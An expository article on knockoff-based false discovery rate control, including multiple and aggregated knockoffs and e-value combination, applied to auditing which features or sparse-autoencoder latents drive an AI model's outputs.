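# Multiple knockoffs and false discovery control in audits of which features drive an AI model's behaviour

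## How do knockoffs limit false discoveries among correlated features?

Knockoffs are synthetic variables that statisticians use as controls when they search a long list of candidate variables for the few that matter to some response. Each candidate gets an artificial copy that resembles it statistically but has no link of its own to the response. The analyst selects a candidate only if it looks clearly more important than its copy. This procedure lets the analyst set in advance a limit on the average share of selections that are false. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the idea for linear regression. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to responses that depend on the variables in any way, and applied it to genetic data from patients with Crohn's disease. People who audit AI models face a similar selection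 problem when they search for the features that drive a model's behaviour.

Suppose an auditor has a trained credit model $f$, the audited model, and several thousand of its outputs. Each output is $f(X)$, where $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ is the list of features for one applicant. A feature is any variable the auditor tests for influence, such as an input column, a word, an image patch or an activation inside the network. The model has a few hundred features, and many are correlated, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. The auditor wants to list the influential ones and say roughly how much of that list is likely to be wrong.

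In audits of language models, the features are often the units, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild the audited model's activations from a much larger set of latents, only a few of which are active at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that researchers commonly interpret each latent as a feature the model uses in its computation. Latents are far from independent. For example, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.

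### Why a ranking carries no error rate

A feature with no influence on the output can still correlate strongly with it, because it correlates with a feature that does have influence. Selecting features by their correlation with the output can therefore pick the wrong ones. Candès and colleagues point out that testing each feature on its own will then produce many "discoveries" that have no influence on the outcome. More data makes this worse, because the correlation is real and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. Selecting by correlation can also miss features that do have influence. For example, if the response is 1 exactly when two fair coin tosses differ, each toss is independent of the response, even though the two together determine it.

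Attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributed to a model's output, seem more promising because they query the model itself. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and stresses that each one depends on choices the user rarely sees, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

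An auditor has no natural cut-off for judging a feature's score. A SHAP value of 0.03 could be a small real effect, or it could be what a feature with no influence typically gets in this dataset. Even zero is not a safe cut-off. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model that uses body mass index and ignores weight. One common version of SHAP fills in absent features with values that are realistic given the present ones. It still gives weight a nonzero score, because knowing someone's weight changes what one expects their body mass index to be. A second version avoids this but feeds the model unrealistic combinations of inputs. Conversely, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a zero score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients does not in general mean that the output is insensitive to the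 feature.

Correlation also makes the ranking unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that when two features are collinear and play symmetric roles, retraining the same model with a new random seed can reverse their SHAP ranking half the time. The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its credit example, the top driver switches between income and the debt-to-income ratio. The scores can still be accurate for each retrained model, but first place among correlated features is weak evidence about anything beyond that one training run.

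The same problem arises with SAE latents. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that predict when a language model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. In one baseline method, 95.5% of the latents that carried predictive weight failed a screen for dependence on artifacts such as prompt format or answer order. A latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any one of four measures. If those measures were unrelated, about 59% of all latents would fail, which is still far below 95.5%.

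### What counts as a false discovery

To give a list an error rate, the auditor first has to say what an error is. Candès and colleagues call a feature null if the response $Y$ is independent of it once all the other features are known:

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j},$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for every feature except the $j$th. This is the conditional independence null. If a credit decision depends on income alone, the debt-to-income ratio will correlate with the decision and still be null, because it adds nothing for someone who already knows the income. In a standard linear or logistic regression the definition usually comes down to the feature's coefficient being zero. (It needs more care when the response is the audited model's own output, which the features determine completely.)

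Under this definition, features that together predict the response can all be null if each is determined by the others. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, let $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$, and let the response depend on $X_1 + X_2$. Any two of the three features determine the third, so each is redundant given the others and all three are null. Adding even a little noise to $X_3$ makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ non-null again. Real features are seldom exact functions of one another, but when they are near-duplicates, the data contain very little evidence about which of them matters.

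The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of null features among those selected. With $\hat S$ for the selected set and $\mathcal{H}_0$ for the set of nulls,

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat S \cap \mathcal{H}_0|}{\max(|\hat S|, 1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when nothing is selected. A procedure controls the FDR at level $q$ if this expectation never exceeds $q$. With $q = 0.1$ and 100 selected features, one would expect about ten to be false.

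Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. The classical approach starts from a p-value for each feature, but nobody knows how to compute valid ones for a complicated response. Textbook p-values can be invalid even for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. When Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 500 observations and 200 features, none of which had any effect, the p-value for a feature fell below 0.05 about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

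### What a knockoff copy must satisfy

A knockoff copy $\tilde X = (\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p)$ must meet two conditions. The first, exchangeability, requires that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged. With three features, for example, if someone swapped each of the second and third columns of the data with its copy, no statistical test on the six columns could detect the swap. The second condition is that, given the original features, the copies contain no further information about the response. This holds automatically if the analyst generates the copies without looking at the response.

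Exchangeability requires the copy of $X_2$ to correlate with $X_1$ exactly as strongly as $X_2$ itself does, so the copy can stand in for a feature that only looks important because of its neighbours. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2019) calls the copies a "negative control" for this reason.

Shuffled copies of the features are easier to make than knockoffs, but they can fail to control false discoveries when features are correlated. Shuffling the rows of the feature data preserves the correlations among the copies and breaks their link to the response, but it also destroys their correlation with the original features. A null feature that correlates with features that do affect the response picks up some of their effect in the regression. Its shuffled copy cannot, so the null feature scores higher than its copy far too often. Barber and Candès simulated 300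 observations of 100 features, with every pair correlated at 0.3 and only the first 30 affecting the response, and set the target FDR at 20%. Over 1,000 trials, the actual FDR was 45.61% with shuffled copies and 12.29% with knockoffs.

To construct exchangeable knockoffs, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features, or at least a good approximation to it, but doesn't need to know anything about how the response depends on them. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge. The approach suits problems where unlabelled data are plentiful and the response is poorly understood.

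### Why the signs of null features are coin flips

The analyst now computes an importance score $Z_j$ for each original feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its copy, from a single analysis that includes both. One common choice is the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero; the score is then the absolute size of the coefficient. The knockoff statistic is the difference

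$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j.$$

A large positive $W_j$ means that the feature scored much higher than its copy. Whatever scores the analyst chooses, swapping feature $j$ with its copy must turn $W_j$ into $-W_j$ and leave every other $W$ unchanged. This sign-flip rule holds only if the scoring procedure treats originals and copies alike.

The error guarantee comes from combining this rule with the two conditions on the copies. Take a null feature $j$.

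1. Swap $X_j$ with $\tilde X_j$. By exchangeability, the joint distribution of features and copies stays the same.
2. The relation to the response also stays the same. Given the other features, $X_j$ had no information about $Y$, and the copies never had any to add. So the joint distribution of features, copies and response together is unchanged.
3. $W$ is a function of exactly those data, so its distribution cannot have changed either.
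4. But the sign-flip rule says that the swap replaced $W_j$ with $-W_j$ and touched nothing else. Therefore $W_j$ is as likely to be $+3$ as $-3$, and this remains true whatever values the other $W$'s take.
5. The same argument works for any group of null features swapped at once, which makes their signs independent of one another.

So, given the absolute sizes of the $W$'s, the signs of the non-zero $W$'s for null features are independent fair coin flips. For a feature that does matter, step 2 does not hold, and its $W$ can be positive more often than negative. The argument does not assume that the score measures importance well. With a poor score, the auditor will miss real features, but the null signs will still be independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

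### From signs to a list

Fair signs make it possible to count errors without knowing which features are null. At any cut-off $t$, the number of nulls with $W_j \ge t$ has the same distribution as the number with $W_j \le -t$. The auditor can observe all the features with $W_j \le -t$, and since this group includes every null one below $-t$, its size serves as a slightly pessimistic estimate of the number of false entries above $t$. Dividing by the number of features above $t$ gives an estimate of the false share. The rule known as knockoff+ adds one to the count and takes the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimate within the target:

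$$T = \text{the smallest } t \text{ for which } \frac{1 + N^-(t)}{N^+(t)} \le q.$$

Here $N^+(t)$ is the number of features with $W_j \ge t$, $N^-(t)$ is the number with $W_j \le -t$, and $t$ runs over the non-zero values of $|W_j|$. The auditor selects every feature with $W_j \ge T$, and selects nothing if no cut-off qualifies.

Take ten features with $W = 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, -3, 2, -1, 1$. The lowest four cut-offs give these figures:

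| Cut-off $t$ | Features with $W \ge t$ | Features with $W \le -t$ | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |

At $q = 0.2$, the lowest cut-off that qualifies is 4, which selects six features. At $q = 0.1$, no features are selected. The numerator is always at least 1, so the ratio can only reach 0.1 if at least ten features meet the cut-off, and only eight of these have a positive $W$. In general, knockoff+ selects either at least $1/q$ features or none. Replacing the $W$ of 9 with 900 would not change either result. If an auditor expects five influential features and wants an FDR of 5%, knockoff+ must select at least 20 features or none, so it will nearly always select none.

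The guarantee fails without the added one in the numerator. Suppose there is a single feature and it is null. Half the time its $W$ is positive, and the ratio without the added one is then 0/1, which meets any target. The procedure therefore selects a false feature in half of all repetitions, so the FDR is 50% even if the target was 5%. Barber and Candès also offer the version without the added one, and prove that it controls a modified FDR with $1/q$ added to the number of selections in the denominator. The two rates are close when many features are selected. In the earlier example, the looser rule at $q = 0.1$ would select the top six features, but the modified FDR would divide by 16 instead of 6, so the modified bound is a poor guide to the actual share of errors.

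The proof for knockoff+ is short in outline. Write $V^+$ for the number of nulls at or above $T$ and $V^-$ for the number at or below $-T$. By the choice of $T$, the false share of the list is at most

$$q \cdot \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-}.$$

If the cut-off were fixed in advance, $V^+$ and $V^-$ would be the numbers of heads and tails in $m$ fair coin tosses, and the expected value of the fraction would be $1 - 2^{-m}$, which is below 1. The actual cut-off, $T$, depends on the data, but Barber and Candès show that the fraction is a supermartingale as the cut-off rises, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current one. Stopping at $T$ therefore cannot raise the expectation above 1, so the FDR is at most $q$ for any number of features and any sample size.

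### Making the copies when features are Gaussian

If the features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, there is an explicit recipe. Given the observed features, draw

$$\tilde X \mid X \sim \mathcal{N}\big(X - D\Sigma^{-1}X,\; 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\big), \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}(s_1, \dots, s_p).$$

The copies then have the same covariances as the originals, both among themselves and with every original except their own. For features scaled to variance 1, the correlation between a feature and its own copy is $1 - s_j$. A larger $s_j$ makes the copy less similar to the original, which can increase power, the ability to detect features that matter (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018, *DeepPINK*). If $s_j = 0$, the copy is identical to the feature, so $W_j$ is zero and the feature can never be selected.

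The analyst cannot always set every $s_j$ to 1, because the covariance matrix in the formula is valid only if $2\Sigma - D$ has no negative eigenvalue. For two features with correlation $\rho$ and a common $s$, this means $s \le 2(1 - \rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$, each copy can be uncorrelated with its original. At $\rho = 0.9$, the best possible $s$ is 0.2, and feature and copy correlate at 0.8. At $\rho = 0.99$, they correlate at 0.98, and the scores will hardly distinguish them. Correlation between features therefore reduces power but leaves the error bound intact. Using one common $s$ for all features is fast, but the most strongly correlated group limits how large it can be, and Candès and colleagues warn of very low power in high dimensions. They also describe choosing each $s_j$ separately by convex optimization, which is slower but usually yields larger values.

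### How far the guarantee reaches

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole exercise, with fresh data and fresh copies each time. A procedure with an FDR of 10% could return a perfect list four times out of five and a list that is half wrong the fifth time. An auditor with one list cannot tell which kind it is. If no feature has any influence, every non-empty list is entirely false, and the guarantee only limits how often such a list appears. *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) derives bounds on the false share of the realised list that hold with high probability and apply to knockoffs, but FDR control does not imply them. FDR control also does not imply that the list is stable. Ren and Barber (2022) note in *Derandomized knockoffs* that a new draw of the copies on the same data can select different features.

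The guarantee also covers only the selected features. In the worked example, tightening the target from 0.2 to 0.1 removed all six selected features, although the evidence about them had not changed. A feature that matters can go unselected because its effect is small, the score measures importance poorly, or its knockoff copy is nearly identical to it. If postcode is missing from the auditor's list, the audit has not shown that the credit model ignores postcode. Where postcode is strongly correlated with other inputs, the knockoff filter had little chance of selecting it.

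## What is gained by drawing several knockoffs at once?

A new draw of the copies can change the selected list because it changes every $W_j$ somewhat. A feature with a strong effect will usually score higher than its copy in any draw, but a weak one may score higher than one copy and lower than the next. *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis* reports that two runs usually select different sets. Ramdas (2026), in *The stable false discovery rate*, notes that the list may also be very sensitive to the analyst's choices, such as the target level or the test statistic.

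Drawing several knockoffs of every feature jointly makes the selection more stable and allows the filter to return shorter lists of features. But each knockoff then has to resemble its original more closely, which reduces power.

### Why short lists are the least stable

The knockoff filter's selections are least stable when the number of influential features is close to $1/q$, the length of the shortest non-empty list that knockoff+ can return. Gimenez and Zou (2019), in *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure*, describe settings where the filter selects many features in half the experiments and none in the other half.

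Suppose that $q = 0.1$ and that nine influential features always have the nine largest values of $|W|$, all positive. The tenth largest value then belongs to a null feature, so across repetitions its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. If it is positive, the estimated false share at that cut-off is 1/10 and the filter returns at least ten features. If it is negative, the filter needs twenty features with positive values before it can return any, so it will almost always return nothing. The evidence for the nine influential features is equally strong in both cases. With 30 influential features, one negative sign among the largest values would hardly matter, because 2/30 is still below 0.1.

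If only five features have any influence, the next five nulls would all have to come out positive to reach the required ten entries, which happens about 3% of the time. At least half of the entries on that list would then be false.

### How simultaneous copies work

An auditor could simply run the filter several times and keep the features that it selects most often. Gimenez and Zou reject this because it breaks the symmetry between the originals and the copies. (Separate runs can be combined, but that takes a different argument.)

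If two Gaussian features have correlation 0.9 and we draw two sets of copies separately, each with $s = 0.2$, then each set is a valid knockoff on its own. The original $X_1$ correlates at 0.9 with both copies of $X_2$. But the first copy of $X_1$ correlates at only 0.71 with the second copy of $X_2$, because the two draws share only the original data. A statistical test could therefore distinguish the original $X_1$ from its copies.

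Gimenez and Zou instead draw $\kappa$ copies of each feature jointly. They require that reordering each feature's original and copies in any way, even differently for different features, leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. They also require that exchanging two versions of a feature, whether original or copy, exchanges their importance scores and leaves the other scores unchanged.

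For each feature, the analyst then records which of its $\kappa + 1$ versions scores highest and by what margin it beats the runner-up. With a single copy, these are the sign and size of $W_j$. The versions of a null feature are interchangeable, even in their relation to the response, so each, including the original, has probability $1/(\kappa+1)$ of scoring highest, whatever the margins are and whichever versions score highest for the other features.

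This means that a null feature produces a win for one of its copies $\kappa$ times as often as a win for its original. Dividing the number of copy wins by $\kappa$ thus gives an estimate of how many original wins are false. The cut-off becomes

$$T = \text{the smallest } t \text{ for which } \frac{1 + N^{\text{copy}}(t)}{\kappa \, N^{\text{orig}}(t)} \le q,$$

where $N^{\text{orig}}(t)$ counts the features whose original wins by at least $t$, and $N^{\text{copy}}(t)$ counts those where a copy does. The analyst selects the features whose original wins by at least $T$. Gimenez and Zou prove that this controls the FDR at level $q$.

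The added one in the numerator is now divided by $\kappa$ too. If no copy wins, the ratio is $1/(\kappa N^{\text{orig}})$, so the shortest possible list has $1/(q\kappa)$ features, rounded up. At $q = 0.1$, that is ten features with one copy, five with two and four with three. In the earlier example of ten features, the single-copy filter selected nothing at $q = 0.1$. If a second copy left every winner and margin unchanged, the estimated false share at a cut-off of 4 would fall from 1/6 to 1/12, and the filter would select the top six.

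The analyst has some freedom in defining both the margin and a win:

- **The margin.** For a null feature, the identity of the winner is independent of the sorted scores, so any function of the sorted scores can serve as the margin. He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of putative causal loci in whole-genome sequencing data via knockoff statistics*, use five copies and measure the gap between the highest score and the median of the rest. They prefer the median because it varies less from draw to draw than the maximum.
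- **The definition of a win.** Emery and Keich (2019), in *Controlling the FDR in variable selection via multiple knockoffs*, also consider counting an original as a winner if it ranks in the top half of its versions. This is easier for a feature with a weak effect, but a null feature then wins half the time, and the minimum list length goes back up to $1/q$.

### Why extra copies must lie closer to the original

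For Gaussian features with covariance $\Sigma$, every version must have covariance $\Sigma$, and any two versions must have covariance $\Sigma - D$ with each other, where $D$ is again the diagonal matrix of the $s_j$. Adding up all $\kappa + 1$ versions gives a vector with covariance

$$(\kappa+1)\big[(\kappa+1)\Sigma - \kappa D\big].$$

No covariance matrix can have a negative eigenvalue, so neither can $\frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa}\Sigma - D$. Gimenez and Zou show that this condition, with non-negative $s_j$, is also sufficient. If all features share one $s$, the limit is

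$$s \le \frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. For two features with correlation $\rho$, that eigenvalue is $1 - \rho$. The table sets the shorter minimum lists against the lowest correlation that each feature can have with its own copies.

| Copies $\kappa$ | Shortest list, $q = 0.1$ | Shortest list, $q = 0.05$ | Correlation with own copies, $\rho = 0.5$ | Correlation with own copies, $\rho = 0.9$ |
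|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The second copy lowers the limit on $s$ the most, by a quarter. However many copies the analyst adds, the limit never falls below half its single-copy value. Emery and Keich found the same limit numerically for linear regression with fixed features, and found that additional copies can often reduce power. They tried to loosen the limit by making copies for a few features at a time. This often raised power in their simulations, but FDR control is no longer proven and can fail when these batches of features are too small.

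The limit does not determine the individual $s_j$. The usual method for single knockoffs brings the $s_j$ as close to 1 as possible in total, which can mean making some very small so that others can be larger. When Gimenez and Zou applied it to random 60-dimensional correlation matrices, a significant proportion of the $s_j$ came out far below $10^{-10}$. The copies of the corresponding features are practically identical to the originals, so the filter cannot select those features. The affected features also varied greatly between samples from the same distribution, which adds further instability.

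Gimenez and Zou propose choosing the $s_j$ to maximise the entropy of the originals and copies together, which roughly means making them as spread out as the constraints allow. For Gaussian features this amounts to minimising

$$-\log\det\Big(\frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa}\Sigma - D\Big) - \kappa\sum_j \log s_j.$$

The second term grows without bound as any $s_j$ approaches zero, so no feature gets a copy identical to itself. In one deliberately extreme test, the features came in groups of three. The middle feature in each group was correlated with both of its neighbours, and only the middle features affected the response. The usual method set $s_j = 0$ for exactly those features and found none of them, while the entropy method had full power.

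### Where power rose and where it fell

Gimenez and Zou tested one, two and three copies on simulated data with 100 features and a yes-or-no response from a logistic model. They used the entropy construction, set the target FDR at $q = 0.1$, and repeated each setting 50 times. Power was high once the number of influential features passed the minimum, which was 10 for one copy, 5 for two and 3.3 for three. The measured FDR stayed below the target. When there were enough influential features for every version to work, power fell slightly with each added copy.

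A stability test held one dataset fixed and drew new knockoff copies 200 times. Once the number of influential features reached the minimum, the filter with several copies consistently selected a large fraction of them. With a single copy, most influential features appeared in only a small share of the runs. Higher average power alone would not establish this stability, because it could come from selecting every feature a little more often, leaving individual lists just as erratic.

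The genetics experiment used real genotypes from about 2,000 people and simulated the responses, so the true answer was known. The genotypes covered 27 segments of chromosome 19, averaging 50 variants each. Gimenez and Zou first removed variants with correlations above 0.95, then picked a few of the rest at random to determine the response. When there were few such variants, a single knockoff had almost no power. Using several knockoffs found more of them than selecting the same number of variants by their correlation with the response. Selecting by correlation failed badly to control the FDR.

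Even with knockoffs, the average share of false discoveries in the genetics experiment sometimes exceeded the target. Gimenez and Zou attribute this to their feature model, which used a Gaussian distribution with an estimated covariance to approximate genotypes that take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Drawing more knockoffs does not correct a wrong feature model.

Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, compared one knockoff copy with five in linear regressions with 300 variables, 30 of which affected the response. Five copies helped when the target false discovery rate $q$ was so strict that $1/q$ exceeded 30, but did worse than one when $1/q$ was far below 30. They point to two reasons for the worse results: the copies resemble the originals more closely, and the ranking of the features is noisier.

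### How many copies an audit needs

The right number of copies depends mainly on how many influential features the auditor expects. If the auditor expects five and wants an FDR of 5%, using four copies instead of one reduces the smallest list the filter can return from 20 features to five. But all five influential features must then beat all their copies, and by larger margins than in any case where a copy wins. A fifth copy allows a list of four, so the filter can still return something if one of the five falls short. If the auditor expects a hundred influential features, one copy is probably the better choice.

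The FDR is a coarser guarantee when lists are short, because one false entry in a list of four makes the list 25% false. If the filter always returned four features, an FDR of 5% would mean that, on average, at most one list in five contained any false entry.

The auditor should fix the number of copies before looking at the outputs. Emery and Keich tried choosing this number from the data, using responses simulated from a fitted linear model. The FDR stayed close to the target in their simulations, but their proof does not cover a number chosen this way.

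In *Knockoff-ML*, Wang, Li and Yang (2025) applied multiple knockoffs at the scale of a tabular audit. They drew five copies of 88 variables for 50,591 intensive-care patients and scored them with SHAP in five kinds of tree-based model. At $q = 0.1$, the filter selected between 15 and 24 variables, depending on the model and on whether the response was death within a week, a month or a year. Every list was longer than the single-copy minimum of ten, so the lower minimum that multiple copies allow was not essential there. The response was a recorded outcome, whereas an audit would use the model's output.

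Drawing more copies helps little when strong correlations make even a single copy nearly identical to its original. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, five copies did not relieve this problem. Their own method, calibrated knockoffs, keeps everything the ordinary filter selects and runs an additional test on the remaining variables, using the error allowance that the filter left unused. It usually found more than multiple knockoffs did and also removes the minimum list length, but it takes more computation. They developed and tested it mainly for linear regression with Gaussian noise, which is far from a neural network audit.

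## How can separate knockoff runs be combined without losing the guarantee?

Instead of drawing several copies jointly, the analyst can run the whole filter $M$ times on the same data, each time with one fresh copy of the features, and then combine the results. Each run is an ordinary knockoff run, so the copies need not lie any closer to the originals than in a single run, and the runs can proceed in parallel.

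Knockoff runs on the same data can disagree widely. Nguyen, Chevalier and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregation of Multiple Knockoffs*, ran the filter 2,500 times on a single simulated dataset with a target FDR of 5%. In a small proportion of runs, more than 20% of the selected features were false discoveries, and a fair number of runs found none of the influential features.

### Why a majority vote carries no FDR bound

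The obvious way to combine runs is to keep the features selected in most of them. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020) note in *Derandomizing Knockoffs* that genetics researchers often report how frequently each variant was selected, but that nobody could give an error guarantee for the set of variants above a given frequency.

A majority vote across runs can select only null features, even when each run's list is mostly correct. In a contrived example, 100 influential features each appear in 45% of the runs, and five null features each appear in 55%. An average run then lists 45 influential features and about three nulls, so roughly 6% of its list is false, but the vote keeps only the five nulls. The FDR guarantee for single runs doesn't rule this out, because it limits the false share of each list, not how often the same nulls recur. In practice, influential features usually recur more often than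 nulls, so votes tend to work reasonably well. But Ren and Barber write that it appears impossible to prove an FDR bound for a fixed frequency threshold.

Voting is still used to combine runs. *One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025), which constructs each feature's copy separately to gain power, keeps the features selected in more than a fixed fraction of its runs.

### Splitting the error budget between runs

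Xie and Lederer (2021), in *Aggregating Knockoffs for False Discovery Rate Control*, combine runs by taking the union of their lists of selected features. The analyst chooses false discovery rate targets $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that add up to $q$, runs knockoff+ once at each target, and keeps every feature that appears on any list. Every false discovery in the union comes from at least one list, and the union is at least as long as each list. The proportion of false discoveries in the union is therefore at most the sum of the proportions in the lists, and the expected value of that sum is at most $q_1 + \dots + q_k = q$. This bound holds however the runs depend on one another.

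To keep the guarantee, each run has to meet a much stricter target. Splitting $q = 0.1$ equally over five runs gives each a target of 0.02, at which knockoff+ selects at least 50 features or none. Xie and Lederer recommend about five runs with targets $q, q/2, q/4$ and so on, and acknowledge that this breaks their condition. The five targets add up to $1.94q$, so at $q = 0.1$ the proven bound on the false discovery rate is 19%.

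In their simulations, with 20 influential features out of 100 or 200, this version had about the same FDR as a single run and more power. The union contains everything selected by its first run, which already uses the full target, so it should have at least as much power as a single run. On gut bacteria data from 8,404 people, the union linked eight phyla to obesity, compared with five for the ordinary filter. Knockoff+ cannot return a list of five at $q = 0.1$, so these lists must come from the looser rule that omits the added 1, which the theorem does not cover.

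### Combining p-values

Nguyen and colleagues turn each run's statistics into p-values. With $N^-(t)$ again counting the features with $W \le -t$, they define

$$\pi_j = \frac{1 + N^-(W_j)}{p} \ \text{ if } W_j > 0, \qquad \pi_j = 1 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In each run, a feature gets a small p-value if few features have equally large negative statistics. Over 25 runs, the analyst takes the 30% quantile of each feature's p-values and divides it by 0.3. The analyst then uses the resulting p-values to select features with either the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which needs independent or positively dependent p-values, or the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli rule, which allows any dependence.

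The theorem covers only the stricter rule, and bounds the FDR by $3.24q$ instead of $q$. This proven version also has very little power. With 100 features and $q = 0.1$, no combined p-value can be smaller than $0.01/0.3 \approx 0.033$, but the rule's most lenient threshold is 0.019, so it can never select anything. With 1,000 features, it selects either at least 250 or none. Nguyen and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg rule instead in their experiments, and the FDR stayed below the target throughout.

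Even the weaker theorem requires the $W_j$ of the null features to be independent and identically distributed, which Ren and Barber call a strong assumption. Knockoffs guarantee fair signs for null features but don't constrain the sizes of their $W_j$, which will be close to zero in a strongly correlated group and can be much larger for an isolated feature. An audit with correlated features will usually violate the assumption. Nguyen and colleagues consider the assumption acceptable in exchange for more stable results and conjecture that a weaker form of independence would be enough.

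### Bounding the number of false discoveries

Ren and colleagues also use a vote, but they change the error measure. Their base procedure goes through the features from the largest $|W_j|$ downwards, selects those with positive $W_j$, and stops at the $v$-th negative one. Because the null signs are fair coin flips, the expected number of nulls it selects is at most $v$. The analyst repeats this with fresh knockoff copies and keeps each feature whose selection frequency $\Pi_j$ is at least $\eta$.

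For a null feature, Markov's inequality gives $P(\Pi_j \ge \eta) \le \mathbb{E}[\Pi_j]/\eta$. Summing over all the nulls, the expected number of false discoveries on the final list is at most $v/\eta$. With $v = 1$ and a majority vote, this bound is two. With 31 runs, it improves to $v$ if, for each null feature, the probability of being selected in exactly $k$ runs never increases with $k$. Simulated null features followed this pattern.

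This argument works because expected counts add up over features. It doesn't carry over to the FDR, which involves a ratio whose denominator is the length of the final list, and that length differs from the length of any run's list. Two expected false entries would be good for a list of 60 but useless for a list of three, and the auditor doesn't know the length beforehand. A bound on the count is more useful when even one false entry would be a serious problem. Ren and colleagues applied a strict version to genetic data from 161,000 men, aiming for at most a 10% chance of any false discovery. It linked eight regions of the genome to prostate cancer, all of which other studies had already reported. Ren and colleagues left FDR control as an open question.

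### What an e-value is

Ren and Barber used e-values to combine separate knockoff runs without losing the guarantee. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the e-value for a true null hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more.

To select features from a list of $p$ e-values, Wang and Ramdas proposed the e-BH rule in 2022. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest, and find the largest $k$ for which

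$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{p}{qk},$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest. Select those $k$ features, or nothing if no $k$ qualifies. With 100 features and $q = 0.1$, a single feature would need an e-value of 1,000 to be selected alone, but on a list of 20 each needs only 50.

The proof of FDR control uses no assumption about dependence. If the rule selects feature $j$ on a list of length $k$, then $e_j \ge p/(qk)$, which rearranges to $1/k \le q e_j/p$. A false entry adds exactly $1/k$ to the false share of the list. Adding up over the nulls and taking expectations gives

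$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \frac{q}{p} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{H}_0} \mathbb{E}[e_j].$$

This is at most $q$ whenever the expected e-values of the null features sum to at most $p$, even if some of those expectations exceed 1. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, call values that meet this looser condition compound e-values.

### Why the knockoff filter is an e-BH procedure

Take a single knockoff+ run with cut-off $T$ and define

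$$e_j = p \cdot \frac{\mathbf{1}\{W_j \ge T\}}{1 + N^-(T)}.$$

Every feature on the run's list gets the same value, $p/(1 + N^-(T))$, and every other feature gets zero.

These are compound e-values because their expected sum over the nulls is at most $p$. The sum is $p$ times the ratio of the number of nulls at or above $T$ to $1 + N^-(T)$. That ratio is at most $V^+/(1+V^-)$, which the original knockoff proof shows has an expectation of at most 1.

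Applying e-BH to these values returns exactly the knockoff list. Suppose the run selects $K$ features at level $q$. Because $T$ is chosen so that $(1 + N^-(T))/K \le q$, each selected feature has an e-value of at least $p/(qK)$, which meets the e-BH requirement for keeping $K$ features. The other features have e-values of zero, so e-BH keeps none of them. In the earlier example of ten features at $q = 0.2$, the cut-off was 4 and no feature had a $W$ of $-4$ or below, so the six selected features each get an e-value of 10, above the required $10/(0.2 \times 6) \approx 8.3$.

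### Averaging over draws

For one run this only restates the filter, but e-values, unlike selected lists, can be averaged across runs and remain valid. If the null e-values have an expected sum of at most $p$ in every run, then so do their averages, because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations. This holds however strongly the runs depend on one another, which matters because they all use the same data. The proof for e-BH therefore applies to the averages too.

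The full procedure has two target levels, one for the runs, $q_{\text{run}}$, and one for the final list, $q$:

1. Draw a fresh knockoff copy of the features and compute the statistics $W_j$.
2. Find the knockoff+ cut-off at level $q_{\text{run}}$ and give each feature its e-value.
3. Repeat both steps $M$ times and average the e-values of each feature.
4. Apply e-BH to the averages at level $q$.

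Ren and Barber prove that the FDR of the final list is at most $q$ for any number of draws and any run level. The runs can use different scores or different ways of making the copies, as long as each run is valid on its own.

The result is still a vote, but each run's vote is weighted and the cut-off adapts to the data. With 100 features, a run gives each feature it selects 100 points if it has no large negative statistics, and 20 points if it has four.

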